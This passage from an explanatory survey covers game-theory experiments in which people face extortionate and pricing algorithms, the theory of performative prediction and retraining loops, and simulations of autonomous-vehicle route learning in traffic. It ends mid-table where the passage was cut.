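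Refusing to cooperate cost people money, but it cost the extortionate program more. Against the strong version, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a person 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. The strategy creates this ratio because a program that gains three points for every point the other side gains also loses about three for every point the other side gives up.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as a concern for fairness, and more than half of the participants reported that equality had affected their decisions. A simple habit of reciprocating may explain much of the result. People cooperated 81% of the time if the program had just cooperated and 22% of the time if it had not. If everyone followed these two averages, then given the programs' rules, people would cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortioners and 63% with the generous programs.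 These figures are close to the observed rates, but the check is rough because the two averages combine all four treatments.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested the strong versions of both strategies with 256 students. It varied the length of the game and whether the students knew they were playing a program. The table shows which strategy earned more for the program.

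| | People knew it was a program | People did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | no significant difference | generous |
| 500 rounds | extortionate | generous |

In the long games with informed players, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. The linear relation implies that people scored about 1.65 against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.13 points, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

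The two experiments are consistent, since the short games with uninformed players repeated the conditions of the earlier study and gave the same result. Longer games matter because the program acts partly at random, so players need many rounds to notice that cooperating earns them more. Knowing that the opponent is a program also matters, because people seem to demand less fairness from a machine. Informed players cooperated more often after the program had defected, which gave them more chances to learn that doing so earned them more. Longer games alone did not help the extortioner, since uninformed players cooperated with it less and less over 500 rounds.

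Wang and colleagues conclude that people cannot avoid extortion in such a game unless they can leave it. This is true if the program never changes its strategy, because resisting only costs the person money. If the program's maker adjusted the strategy to raise profits, resisting could earn the person more later, as in strategic teaching. Hilbe and colleagues point to theoretical work in which extortioners succeed only if they stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than the other side. A company that updates its program often may therefore be easier to discipline than one that doesn't.

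Experiments between people suggest that extortion by people also works only under favourable conditions. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, it was profitable for players with more power. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, it was profitable only once the experimenters added a €10 bonus. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts just ended cooperation.

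### When people can hand pricing to an algorithm

Regulators worry that pricing algorithms will learn to collude by keeping prices high without any agreement between the firms. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 300 people, 200 of whom could choose to use such an algorithm. Two firms each set a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers, who would pay at most 4, bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were equal. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round.

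The algorithm had learned its rule by Q-learning in simulations and did not learn during the experiment. It charged 4 if both firms had charged 4 in the last round, or if both had charged 1. Otherwise, it charged 1. If a firm undercut it, the algorithm therefore charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4.

All participants first practised against the algorithm. They then played five games, each with a new partner. After every round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing, so games lasted 20 rounds on average. One group played without the algorithm, a second could hand over all their pricing to it for a whole game, and a third could ask for its recommendations and override them.

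| | Average market price, first game | Average market price, fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Full delegation available | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Recommendations available | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Letting firms delegate fully to an algorithm raised prices at first, but by the fifth game prices were highest in the group without algorithms, where people had gradually learned to collude. In the full-delegation group, the price stayed at 4 whenever both firms delegated fully, but after the first game this happened in only about a quarter of the markets.

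In 44 of the 127 markets where only one firm delegated its pricing to the algorithm, the person setting the other firm's price undercut it in a two-round cycle. In the first round, the person charged 3 while the algorithm charged 4, so the person earned 180 and the algorithm's user earned nothing. In the second, both charged 1 and earned 30, which reset the algorithm's price to 4. The cycle averages 105 per round for the person and 15 for the algorithm's user, whereas both would earn 120 if the person always charged 4. After such experiences, fewer people delegated in later games.

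Normann and colleagues argue that the undercutters knew they were giving up money and wanted to beat their opponent. The payoffs fit this explanation, since an undercutter gave up 15 per round to cost the other person 105. But confusion may also have contributed. They cite an experiment by Duffy and co-authors in which most people defected too often against a robot whose strategy they knew, even though there was no other person to beat.

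Recommendations failed for a different reason. When the algorithm recommended a price of 1, people charged more in roughly a third to two fifths of cases, possibly to restore high prices. But the algorithm kept recommending 1 until both firms had charged 1. The first spell of low-price recommendations lasted two rounds on average and as many as 21. The rule can restore collusion after one round when two copies follow it exactly, but it can keep prices low when people follow it only some of the time.

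### A person and an algorithm that did collude

In *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite result with an algorithm based on extortion. Forty students each played 600 rounds of a Cournot market against it. The price was 120 divided by total output, and each unit cost 10 to produce. At the Nash equilibrium, each side produced 3 units, the price was 20 and each earned 40. If both produced the minimum of 0.1, the price rose to 600 and each earned 69.

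The algorithm chose its output so that, if the person repeated their last output, the algorithm's profit above 40 would be 1.296 times the person's profit above 40. A person who always chose the same output would therefore do best with the minimum, which should earn them about 65 and the algorithm about 73. In the last 200 rounds, the median profit was 64.8 for the person and 70.3 for the algorithm, and the median price was 558.

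Some people must have kept competing, because average human output in the last 300 rounds was 0.92 units, well above the median of 0.27. People could also collude without an algorithm. In an earlier experiment with the same market, pairs of people reached a median profit of 68.5, though they took about 800 rounds instead of about 400. The comparison of speeds is rough because the two experiments differed in other ways too.

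Zhou and colleagues call this kind of collusion inevitable, but their own analysis contradicts that. If the algorithm took too large a share, a person could earn more by alternating between two outputs. With a ratio of 3, switching between outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 would earn 59.9 per round, compared with 54.3 for staying at 0.1. The ratio of 1.296 is the highest that rules out such two-step cycles. Zhou and colleagues found that a three-step cycle can beat constant collusion even at a ratio of 1, where the algorithm takes no extra share. The participants apparently did not find such a cycle, unlike the person who "tricked" the best-responding program.

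Several differences could explain why prices rose in this experiment but not in the delegation experiment. Zhou and colleagues assigned the algorithm to every market, and each person faced it for 600 rounds and knew it was a program. Extortion worked under the same conditions in the prisoner's dilemma. In the delegation experiment, people chose whether to use the algorithm, met a new partner after about 20 rounds and had to guess whether that partner was using it. Undercutting there also cost another person money, not just a program, and a slightly lower price won every customer, whereas in the Cournot market a small change in output had only a small effect. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

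A study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors (2024), cited by Normann and colleagues, found that where two stations competed, profit margins were significantly higher if both used pricing algorithms. If only one did, margins were similar to those under human pricing. The study agrees with the finding that prices stayed high when both sides delegated fully. Unlike the Cournot experiment, it gives no sign that a single algorithm can draw a human competitor into collusion.

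### Loss aversion and mixed equilibria

The theory of mixed equilibria assumes that players care only about their average payoff. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on risky choices, people instead compare results with a reference point, such as what they expected, and a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

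Such preferences can move a mixed equilibrium. In a game named after Jack Ochs, the first player wins 4 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B, and otherwise the second player wins 1. For a first player who cares about average winnings, A and B are equally good when the second player chooses A 20% of the time. Someone who overweights small probabilities finds the unlikely prize of 4 more attractive, so that figure drops to 12% with the usual parameters and a reference point of zero. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) cites an analysis by Leclerc in which it falls to about 5%.

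Loss aversion can also remove an equilibrium. People who compare results with what they expect may dislike randomising, because it adds possible disappointments, which they feel more strongly than pleasant surprises of the same size. If a game has only a mixed equilibrium and one player refuses to mix, no equilibrium of the usual kind remains. Leclerc shows that this can happen in Ochs's game. An equilibrium exists again if we require only that the players' beliefs about each other are consistent, and the 5% comes from this weaker kind of equilibrium. But in the sender's game against the filter, the two options are mirror images, so randomising half and half remains an equilibrium under prospect theory.

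Waldner and colleagues simulated games between learners with these preferences and ordinary Q-learners. The "humans" were programs that followed prospect theory, so the results show what the theory implies, not how people behave. In Ochs's game, play clustered around several values, none of them the predicted 5%. In a version of matching pennies where the learners remembered the last two rounds, some simulated humans chose one side nine times out of ten, yet both players earned about the same. Across all the games, neither kind of learner had a clear advantage.

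One of the paper's conclusions does not follow from its simulations, which included a game that Vincent Crawford designed to have no equilibrium for players who dislike mixing. Every pair of learners settled on single actions, including pairs of ordinary Q-learners. Waldner and colleagues take this as support for Crawford's argument and attribute the ordinary Q-learners' behavior to noise. A simpler explanation is that, with the payoffs printed in the paper, one action gives the first player more whatever the second player does. The game therefore has an equilibrium in single actions, which any sensible learner should find.

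### People and language models

A language model is harder to analyse than any of these programs, because nobody has written down its strategy and it can talk. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) presents its experiment as probably the first controlled one in which people converse with an AI partner throughout a repeated game with no fixed end. The 234 participants played prisoner's dilemmas against either a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another person. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Jiang, Wang and Hui, in which people and language models mostly cooperated in games with a fixed number of rounds.

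Conversation could change the loop considerably. In the experiments on extortion, a person could learn what the program would do only by trial and error, which took hundreds of rounds. A chatbot can announce its strategy before the first round, and the person can propose a different one. Whether this helps depends on both sides keeping their word.

*Playing Against the Machine* reports earlier findings that GPT-4, an older language model, tends not to forgive even a single defection. A person who defected once to see what would happen could lose its cooperation for the rest of the game, whereas the generous programs gave people many chances to return to cooperation. GPT-4 also does not respond to how likely the game is to continue, although this strongly affects how much people cooperate. People may therefore misjudge such a partner if they expect it to react as a person would.

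Language models are not yet good substitutes for human players, though simulating people with them would be quicker. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small open models with human data over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. None of the models matched people's rate of cooperation.

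## What happens when a model is retrained on behaviour it has changed?

Most people who adapt to an AI system do so in everyday activities, such as applying for a loan or choosing a video, rather than by playing a game against it. A company records what they do and later fits a new model to the records. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this loop its standard mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

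In this framework, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of the data people produce while the company uses that model. When the company retrains, it chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss, or prediction error, on data from D(θ). The new model then changes the data again.

### Stable and optimal models

Suppose an online course tells each student how likely they are to pass. Half the students did well on an entry test and half did badly. Without predictions, 70% of the strong group and 30% of the weak group would pass. But good predictions encourage students and bad ones discourage them. Each percentage point by which a prediction is above or below 50% moves the actual chance of passing by 0.2 points in the same direction. The model predicts 50% + θ for the strong group and 50% − θ for the weak group. (The mathematics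 is that of a biased coin in Perdomo and colleagues' paper.)

If the course starts by predicting 70% for the strong group, 74% of them pass. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, after which 74.8% pass, and so on until both figures reach 75%. The model that predicts 75% and 25% is performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model.

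A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after people respond to it. In this example, the stable model and the optimal model differ.

| Prediction for the strong group | Share of the strong group who pass | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overestimates the strong group's results and underestimates the weak group's, but this exaggeration makes students' results easier to predict. The model is optimal only in minimising the course's loss. In the weak group, the share who pass falls from 25% to 23%.

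In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compare a stable model to a Nash equilibrium, because the company takes the current data as given. They compare an optimal model to a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the company moves first and anticipates the response.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a stable model can even be the worst one available. Suppose the entry test is meaningless, so half of each group would pass without predictions, but raising a group's prediction by one percentage point now raises its pass rate by 0.6 points. Retraining settles on 50% for everyone, with a squared error of 0.25. If the course predicted 100% for one group and 0% for the other, 80% of the first group would pass and 80% of the second would fail, and the error would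 drop to 0.20. The stable model has the highest error of any model, but the others lower the error only by steering students according to a meaningless test.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model from any start if εβ/γ is below 1.

| Constant | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ε (sensitivity) | How far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit |
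| β (smoothness) | How much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit |
| γ (strong convexity) | How sharply the loss curves upwards, at the least |

The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance we would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.

The condition comes from following a change once around the loop. A change of one unit in the model moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss at the old best fit by at most εβ. The new best fit is where the slope is zero again. Since the slope changes by at least γ for each unit the model moves, the best fit moves by at most εβ/γ. This ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain, and if it is below 1, retraining is a contraction. In the course example with the meaningful test, ε is 0.2 and β and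 γ are both 2, so the limit is 0.2, which is also the actual gain.

Convergence therefore depends on the company's choice of loss as well as on how people respond to the model. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge however weakly people respond. Suppose the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome y is a small positive multiple of θ, and the loss is y·θ. If θ starts positive, so does y, and retraining picks θ = −1 because that gives the lowest loss for that y. The outcome then becomes negative, so the next retraining picks θ = 1, and the model alternates between the two extremes for ever.

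Retraining can converge when the gain is just below 1, even if the model influences behaviour far more than anything else does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on how a platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining eventually ranks the items by quality, because each round leaves 90% of the previous model's error, so about a third of the original error remains after ten rounds.

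Some loops converge without meeting the theoretical condition that guarantees convergence. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using the credit records of 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. When the lender updated its model one gradient step at a time, none of the settings met the condition for that method, yet the loop converged when borrowers responded weakly. It diverged when they responded strongly. The simulation used real records but assumed how borrowers would respond, so it shows how the method behaves under one kind of response.

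### An outcome that flips at one half

Suppose all students at a school are alike, and a model predicts the probability θ that a student will fail. If θ is at least one half, the school provides a tutor and the student passes. Otherwise the student gets no help and fails.

If the model starts at θ = 0, nobody gets a tutor and everyone fails. The school retrains on these results and gets θ = 1. Now everyone gets a tutor and passes, so the next model is θ = 0 again. With each retraining, θ keeps alternating between 0 and 1, and every prediction is wrong. This is another example from Perdomo and colleagues, again with a story added.

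No stable model exists here, because any θ below one half produces only failures and any other θ produces only passes. The optimal model is θ = ½, with a squared error of 0.25. The convergence condition does not apply because an arbitrarily small change in θ can reverse every result, which no finite ε can describe. Such jumps are plausible wherever people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence of a jump in Wisconsin public schools, which target help at students whose predicted chance of graduating is low.

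### Several learners who change each other's data

Companies often retrain on data that their competitors' models have also influenced. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) describes banks that each predict loan defaults. If one bank tightens its lending rules, more applicants go to the other banks, which changes those banks' data.

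Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, derive a test for such networks. Let a_ij be the most by which a change of one unit in learner j's model can shift the slope of learner i's loss. Let μ_i be the curvature of learner i's loss, as γ was for a single learner. By the same argument as before, learner i's best fit then moves by at most a_ij/μ_i. These ratios form the reflexivity matrix Γ:

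Γ_ij = a_ij/μ_i

If the vector d lists each learner's distance from equilibrium, those distances are at most Γd after one round of retraining and at most Γᵗd after t rounds. When the spectral radius of the matrix Γ is below 1, Γᵗ shrinks to zero, so the learners converge to a unique stable combination of models wherever they start. With one learner, this reduces to the earlier condition for a single model.

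Suppose three lenders form a ring in which lender 1's model influences only lender 2's data, lender 2's model influences only lender 3's data, and lender 3's model influences only lender 1's data. Each ratio in the ring is 0.7. If lender 1 is one unit from equilibrium, lender 2 is at most 0.7 units away after one retraining, lender 3 at most 0.49 after two, and lender 1 at most 0.343 after three. The spectral radius is 0.7, so the ring is stable.

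An older test, from *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022), gives each learner a single number for its sensitivity to everyone's models and requires the square root of the sum of these numbers' squares to be below 1. For the ring, this is √(3 × 0.7²), or about 1.21, so the test cannot confirm that the ring is stable. With 100 lenders it would be 7, although the spectral radius would still be 0.7. The test leaves out who influences whom. If each of the three lenders influenced both of the others with a ratio of 0.7, the spectral radius would be 1.4, and the lenders really could diverge.

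### What a failed test means

Mahrous and Di Pietro stress that a spectral radius above 1 does not show that a particular group of learners is unstable. One reason is that Γ records only the size of each influence, not its direction. Suppose two learners each react to their own past model with a slope of 0.6. Learner 1 also reacts to learner 2 with a slope of 0.6, and learner 2 reacts to learner 1 with a slope of −0.6. The spectral radius of Γ is 1.2, but disturbances shrink to about 85% of their previous size each round because the opposite reactions partly cancel.

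Mahrous and Di Pietro prove a worst-case result above the threshold. For every spectral radius of 1 + δ, with δ up to 1, they construct a system in which a hidden factor puts the equilibrium far to one side or far to the other. The data are so noisy that the learners cannot reliably tell which, and choosing the wrong side adds at least a fixed amount to their loss each round. Whatever learning rule the learners use, their expected total excess loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

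However, the proof covers only the first 1/(2δ) rounds, which is 50 rounds for a spectral radius of 1.01 and one round for 1.5. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for spectral radii above 1, but it does not show that losses keep growing indefinitely or that most systems above the threshold behave this way.

### From stability to chaos

The learning rate can also determine what happens. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners who all predict the same outcome and whose combined influence works against their predictions. Investors are in this position if trading on a signal makes it less useful. Each learner splits a total weight of 1 between two signals and adjusts the split using a form of multiplicative weights with learning rate η. L is the sum of the learners' influences.

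In the paper's numerical example, the stable share of the first signal is 0.7. If all learners start alike, each round multiplies the odds of the first signal, p/(1 − p), by

exp(−20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7))

where p is its current share. Near the stable point, this multiplies a deviation by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). With η = 0.05, the learners converge if L is below about 8.5. The table shows three cases, the last of which comes from Piliouras and Yu's simulation. If each learner has an influence of 1, L is the number of learners.

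| Combined influence L | What happens to the first signal's share when η = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 8 | Converges to 0.7 |
| 9 | Alternates between about 0.57 and 0.83 |
| 14 | Becomes chaotic |

For two signals, Piliouras and Yu prove under mild conditions that, at any fixed learning rate, some level of combined influence leads to chaos. A market could therefore become unpredictable because more learners join, even if none of them changes its method. But for a given number of learners, a low enough learning rate generally restores convergence. Eight learners converge in the example although the spectral radius of Γ is 8, because they take small steps instead of retraining fully each time. Small steps help here, as in the spammer's loop, because the reaction opposes the original change.

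### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

When people's response is continuous and the model's parameters have limits, a stable model usually exists even if retraining does not converge. However, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. This holds when εβ/γ is barely above 1, the loss is a squared error and people's response is linear in the parameters. In this linear case, the limits on the parameters make the problem hard, because without them we could find a stable model by solving a system of linear equations.

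The proof starts with any rule T for which it is hard to find a state that T leaves unchanged. It then has people respond so that retraining moves the model only a small fraction of the way from θ towards T(θ). The stable models are exactly the states that T leaves unchanged, so finding one is just as hard, even though εβ/γ is only slightly above 1 because the model barely moves at each step. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that any method that learns only by trying models and seeing what retraining returns can need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

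A company can avoid the problem by choosing at random among several models. Farina and Perdomo call such a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that if a company updates its model by any no-regret algorithm, a random choice among all the models it has used so far becomes stable, however people respond, even if their response jumps at a threshold.

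In the school example, it is enough to retrain on all past results instead of only the latest. Each new θ is then the share of past results that were failures, which gives

0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7, …

The models approach θ = ½. After 100 rounds, their average squared error is 0.275, compared with 0.250 for θ = ½, the best single prediction for the same 100 results. The mixture is therefore within about 0.025 of stability, and the gap keeps shrinking. A mixture of the original alternating models would not be stable, because they are wrong every time, with an average error of 1.

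The theorem relies on a no-regret guarantee that holds whatever the other side does, including when people produce data in response to the model. The remaining difference, between the data the company sees and the averages that D(θ) describes, is as likely to favour one model as another, so it averages out over many rounds.

Students' outcomes can keep changing even when the mixture of models is stable. The school's predictions end up at or just below one half, but it gives everyone a tutor when θ = ½ and nobody one when θ is slightly lower. In the long run, the school therefore provides tutors in every other round, and all its students alternately pass and fail. The school can't use the average model instead, because if it always predicted one half, every student would pass and the prediction would be wrong. In some cases, one model can replace the mixture. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback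 Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), also by Farina and Perdomo, shows that this works under the restrictive conditions for which earlier research had already found single stable models.

### Stable mixtures and growing losses

Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to any number of learners. This is compatible with the unavoidable losses above Mahrous and Di Pietro's threshold because the two results measure losses against different benchmarks. A stable mixture has to do about as well as the best single model for all the data together, whereas Mahrous and Di Pietro compare each learner with the best model for the current round.

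The school example shows how much these benchmarks can differ. Over 100 rounds, the total squared error is about 27.5, compared with 25 for the best fixed prediction, an excess of only 2.5. But all students in a round have the same result, so the best prediction for each round would have made no error, and the excess over that benchmark is the full 27.5. The excess over the best fixed prediction grows ever more slowly, so the run approaches stability by that measure, while the excess over the best prediction for each round keeps growing by about 0.25 per round.

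The theorems also make different assumptions about losses. Farina and Perdomo assume that losses have an upper limit, whereas losses in Mahrous and Di Pietro's construction can be arbitrarily large.

### Do people have a fixed response?

The notation D(θ) implies that people's behaviour depends only on the model in use, and Perdomo and colleagues state explicitly that the same model must produce the same data whenever the company deploys it. This is a reasonable approximation if people react quickly enough to finish adjusting before the next retraining and return to their old behaviour when the old model returns. Applicants who tailor a form to a published scoring rule may come close to meeting these conditions.

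People who remember earlier models respond more gradually. Farina and Perdomo describe a version by Gavin Brown and co-authors in which each round's data mix the previous data with the response to the new model. Slow responses, like smaller steps by the company, can steady a loop in which people's reactions oppose the change in the model, but not one in which they amplify it. A company that estimated D(θ) from the first weeks after a release could underestimate people's eventual response.

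As people learn, their response to a model changes. For example, borrowers may get better at faking an application as the tricks spread. Hardt proves that if the gain stays below some fixed limit under 1, the influence of the first model fades even when people's response varies over time. But the model may then keep changing as people's response changes, instead of settling.

Language models show what can happen if the people change for good. Hardt analyses a model that a company repeatedly trains on a mixture of human text and the model's own output. If a tenth of each training set is new human text, and human writing never changes, the model's distance from human writing shrinks by 10% per round. (This assumes unlimited data. With limited samples, chance errors add neutral drift.)

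Suppose people also adopt the model's style permanently, moving a tenth of the way towards it each round. The gap between human and machine writing closes even faster, but the two meet halfway between the original human style and the first model's. The company sees the model fit human writing better and better. It can detect the lasting change in how people write only by comparing new text with older text, and restoring the first model would not bring back the data it originally produced.

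A version of Farina and Perdomo's theorem applies to people with memories and makes no assumption about how the data depend on past models. It guarantees that, on average, no fixed model would have done much better on the data that actually arrived. But like any no-regret guarantee, it cannot show whether a different series of models would have left people with better skills or different preferences.

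People who act together can also steer the model instead of just responding to it. Suppose a delivery platform's model estimates the lowest pay that couriers will accept for a job. If each courier acts alone and accepts anything above 5, the model learns to offer 5. If the couriers agree to refuse any offer below 8 until the platform has retrained the model, it learns to offer 8. The couriers lose some income at first, like the players who taught a program to produce less. They accept an offer of 6 before the agreement and refuse it afterwards, so no single D(θ) describes both periods. The platform could not have predicted this change by measuring each courier's responses separately.

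## What has happened when people and AI adapted to each other in traffic and in Go?

Couriers who act together can steer a platform's model, and a company that routes many cars can steer the other drivers on the road. Researchers have followed in some detail how both sides adapt in traffic and in the board game Go. The traffic studies use simulated drivers, while the evidence from Go includes real players.

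### Route choice as a game

Every morning, drivers choose a route to work, and each road gets slower as more of them choose it. Game theorists call this a repeated congestion game. The game is at a user equilibrium when no driver could shorten their trip by being the only one to switch routes. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the payoff is a short travel time.

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, study a city with 1,000 drivers and two routes. Route A takes 5 minutes when it is empty but fills up quickly, while route B takes 15 minutes but has more room. If q_A drivers use A and q_B use B, the travel times in minutes are

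t_A = 5·(1 + (q_A/500)²)

t_B = 15·(1 + (q_B/800)²)

If drivers care only about time, about 755 use A at the user equilibrium, and every trip takes 16.4 minutes. The average trip would be shortest, at 14.8 minutes, if only 597 drivers used A. But A would then take 12.1 minutes and B 18.8, so drivers on B would switch to A. Because this is a potential game, drivers who switch one at a time, and only to save time, end up at the 16.4-minute equilibrium.

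In the simulation, drivers also have personal tastes, and they sometimes choose at random. After each trip, they move their estimated travel time for the route they used a fifth of the way towards the time it took. After 200 days, a centrally controlled fleet replaces some of the drivers. Its controller has the number of drivers who will take each route that day and splits the fleet's cars accordingly. The controller optimises directly instead of learning, but the remaining drivers keep adapting, so the fleet and the drivers still respond to each other.

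A small fleet that minimises its own travel time sends all its cars along A, which speeds up its trips and slows down everyone else's. Once the fleet makes up more than about a quarter of traffic, its cars and the human drivers both travel faster than before, and the human drivers gain more. This is because a large fleet's cars hold each other up on A, so the fleet sends some along B, which brings traffic closer to the best split.

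A large fleet that tries to slow human drivers down can keep traffic oscillating, because it can change its routes overnight while drivers adjust over many days. Travel times then get longer for everyone, including the fleet.

### Why ten learners can fail where one succeeds

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, replaced drivers with vehicles that learn routes by reinforcement learning. Their network has only 22 drivers and two routes. Cars on the shorter route must give way where the routes meet. If everyone takes the shorter route, there is nobody to give way to, and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the longer route, the average is 65.9 seconds, but a driver who switched to the shorter one alone would have to wait for a gap. Both situations are user equilibria, meaning that no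 driver can get a faster trip by switching routes alone.

When a single learning vehicle joined 21 drivers who all used the shorter route, it quickly learned to use that route too, whichever of the tested algorithms it ran. The drivers repeated their choices, so each route's travel time stayed the same from day to day, and the vehicle only had to try both routes to compare them.

When ten vehicles learn at the same time, they change each other's travel times. At first they all try both routes, and those on the longer route hold up those on the shorter one. This makes the shorter route look slow, although everyone would be best off if they all used it. Algorithms that reuse old experience have another problem, because they learn from days when the other vehicles behaved differently.

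Only two of the seven algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, learned to use the shorter route. Both learn from recent trips and limit how much a vehicle's behaviour can change in one update. They still needed thousands of simulated days, and the full run of about 8,000 days equals 22 years of daily commuting. The table shows the average trip of all 22 cars after training, for runs that began at the better equilibrium.

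| Vehicles' algorithm | Drivers never change route | Drivers sometimes switch |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 54.0 s | 72.3 s |
| IPPO | 57.4 s | 70.1 s |
| QMIX | 67.0 s | 65.6 s |
| Independent Q-learning | 68.3 s | 65.9 s |
| Independent soft actor-critic | 71.8 s | 68.1 s |

In the main experiment, the 12 remaining drivers never changed route once the vehicles started to learn, so it tested only how the vehicles adapted to the drivers. In a second version, drivers switched routes with a probability of 10%. There, vehicles trained with IPPO and MAPPO learned to take the longer route, and the average trip took longer than at either equilibrium. The drivers' trips became slower than the vehicles', probably because drivers still on the shorter route had to give way.

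This resembles the way occasional mistakes can favour the safer of two conventions, but drivers who switch at random are not learning. Real drivers who had to wait every morning would probably follow the vehicles to the longer route, which would bring the average back to about 66 seconds. The experiment shows that the better equilibrium is fragile, but it doesn't show how people would respond.

### Rewarding vehicles for their effect on others

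A different reward can solve the learning problem in this small network. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) reran each simulated day without a given vehicle to measure how much time the others would have saved, and included this effect in the vehicle's reward. With one form of Q-learning, the vehicles' average trip fell from 64.1 to 56.8 seconds, and the drivers' fell from 70.3 to 50.9 seconds. The drivers' routes were again fixed.

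The small network makes this easy, because the best outcome for each vehicle is also the best for everyone. The researchers also tested the method on the road network of the French town of Saint-Arnoult, with 111 simulated drivers, ten of whom switched to vehicles that learn. Total travel time fell by only 5 seconds out of 7.6 hours, less than the variation between runs with the selfish reward. Almost all the learning vehicles' own gain came from one car. This test gives little reason to expect a benefit in real towns.

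### Larger towns

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compared four learning algorithms in three towns. The researchers replaced 40% of the drivers with self-driving vehicles and trained the vehicles for 6,000 simulated days, while the other drivers followed habits they had already learned. The table shows the average trip time in minutes from the best of three runs for each algorithm.

| Town | Drivers at the start | All drivers, before | Vehicles, best learning algorithm | Vehicles, fixed rule |
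|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Arnoult | 222 | 3.15 | 3.12 | 3.01 |
| Provins | 523 | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.76 |
| Ingolstadt | 1,035 | 4.21 | 4.55 | 4.37 |

The fixed rule always picks the route that would be fastest on empty roads. It beat all four learning algorithms in every town, although it ignores congestion. MAPPO, which nearly reached the optimum in the 22-driver network, did little better than random choice here. (The comparison with the time before is rough, because that average covers all drivers and not just those whom the vehicles replaced.)

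In a later study, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) had more success in two of the same towns. They trained the vehicles for 10,000 days with an algorithm called REINFORCE. When vehicles replaced 40% of drivers in Ingolstadt, their trips were 3.7% shorter than those of the drivers they replaced, while the remaining drivers' trips became 1.7% longer. The vehicles also received estimates of current travel times, so it is unclear whether the algorithm, the longer training or this information explains the better results.

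When the vehicles' reward gave a small weight to their effects on others, the drivers' loss fell to 1.1%, and the vehicles did slightly better than before. A larger weight slowed the vehicles and traffic as a whole. But vehicles with the new reward can do worse than those in the same fleet that keep the selfish one. When only the 10% of vehicles with the largest effect on traffic received the new reward, their trips became 0.2% longer than before, while those of the selfish vehicles became 4.2% shorter. Owners who could choose the setting would therefore be tempted to pick the selfish one.

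The drivers in this study couldn't move away from roads that the vehicles had filled, so the 1.7% loss doesn't include any response from them. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) let both sides learn. It simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and replaced 377 of them with autonomous vehicles that used deep Q-learning. The drivers' habits stayed fixed for 3,000 days while the vehicles learned, and then both groups adapted for another 2,000 days. The table compares travel times at the end with those before the vehicles arrived.

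| Vehicles' goal | Vehicles' trips | Drivers' trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
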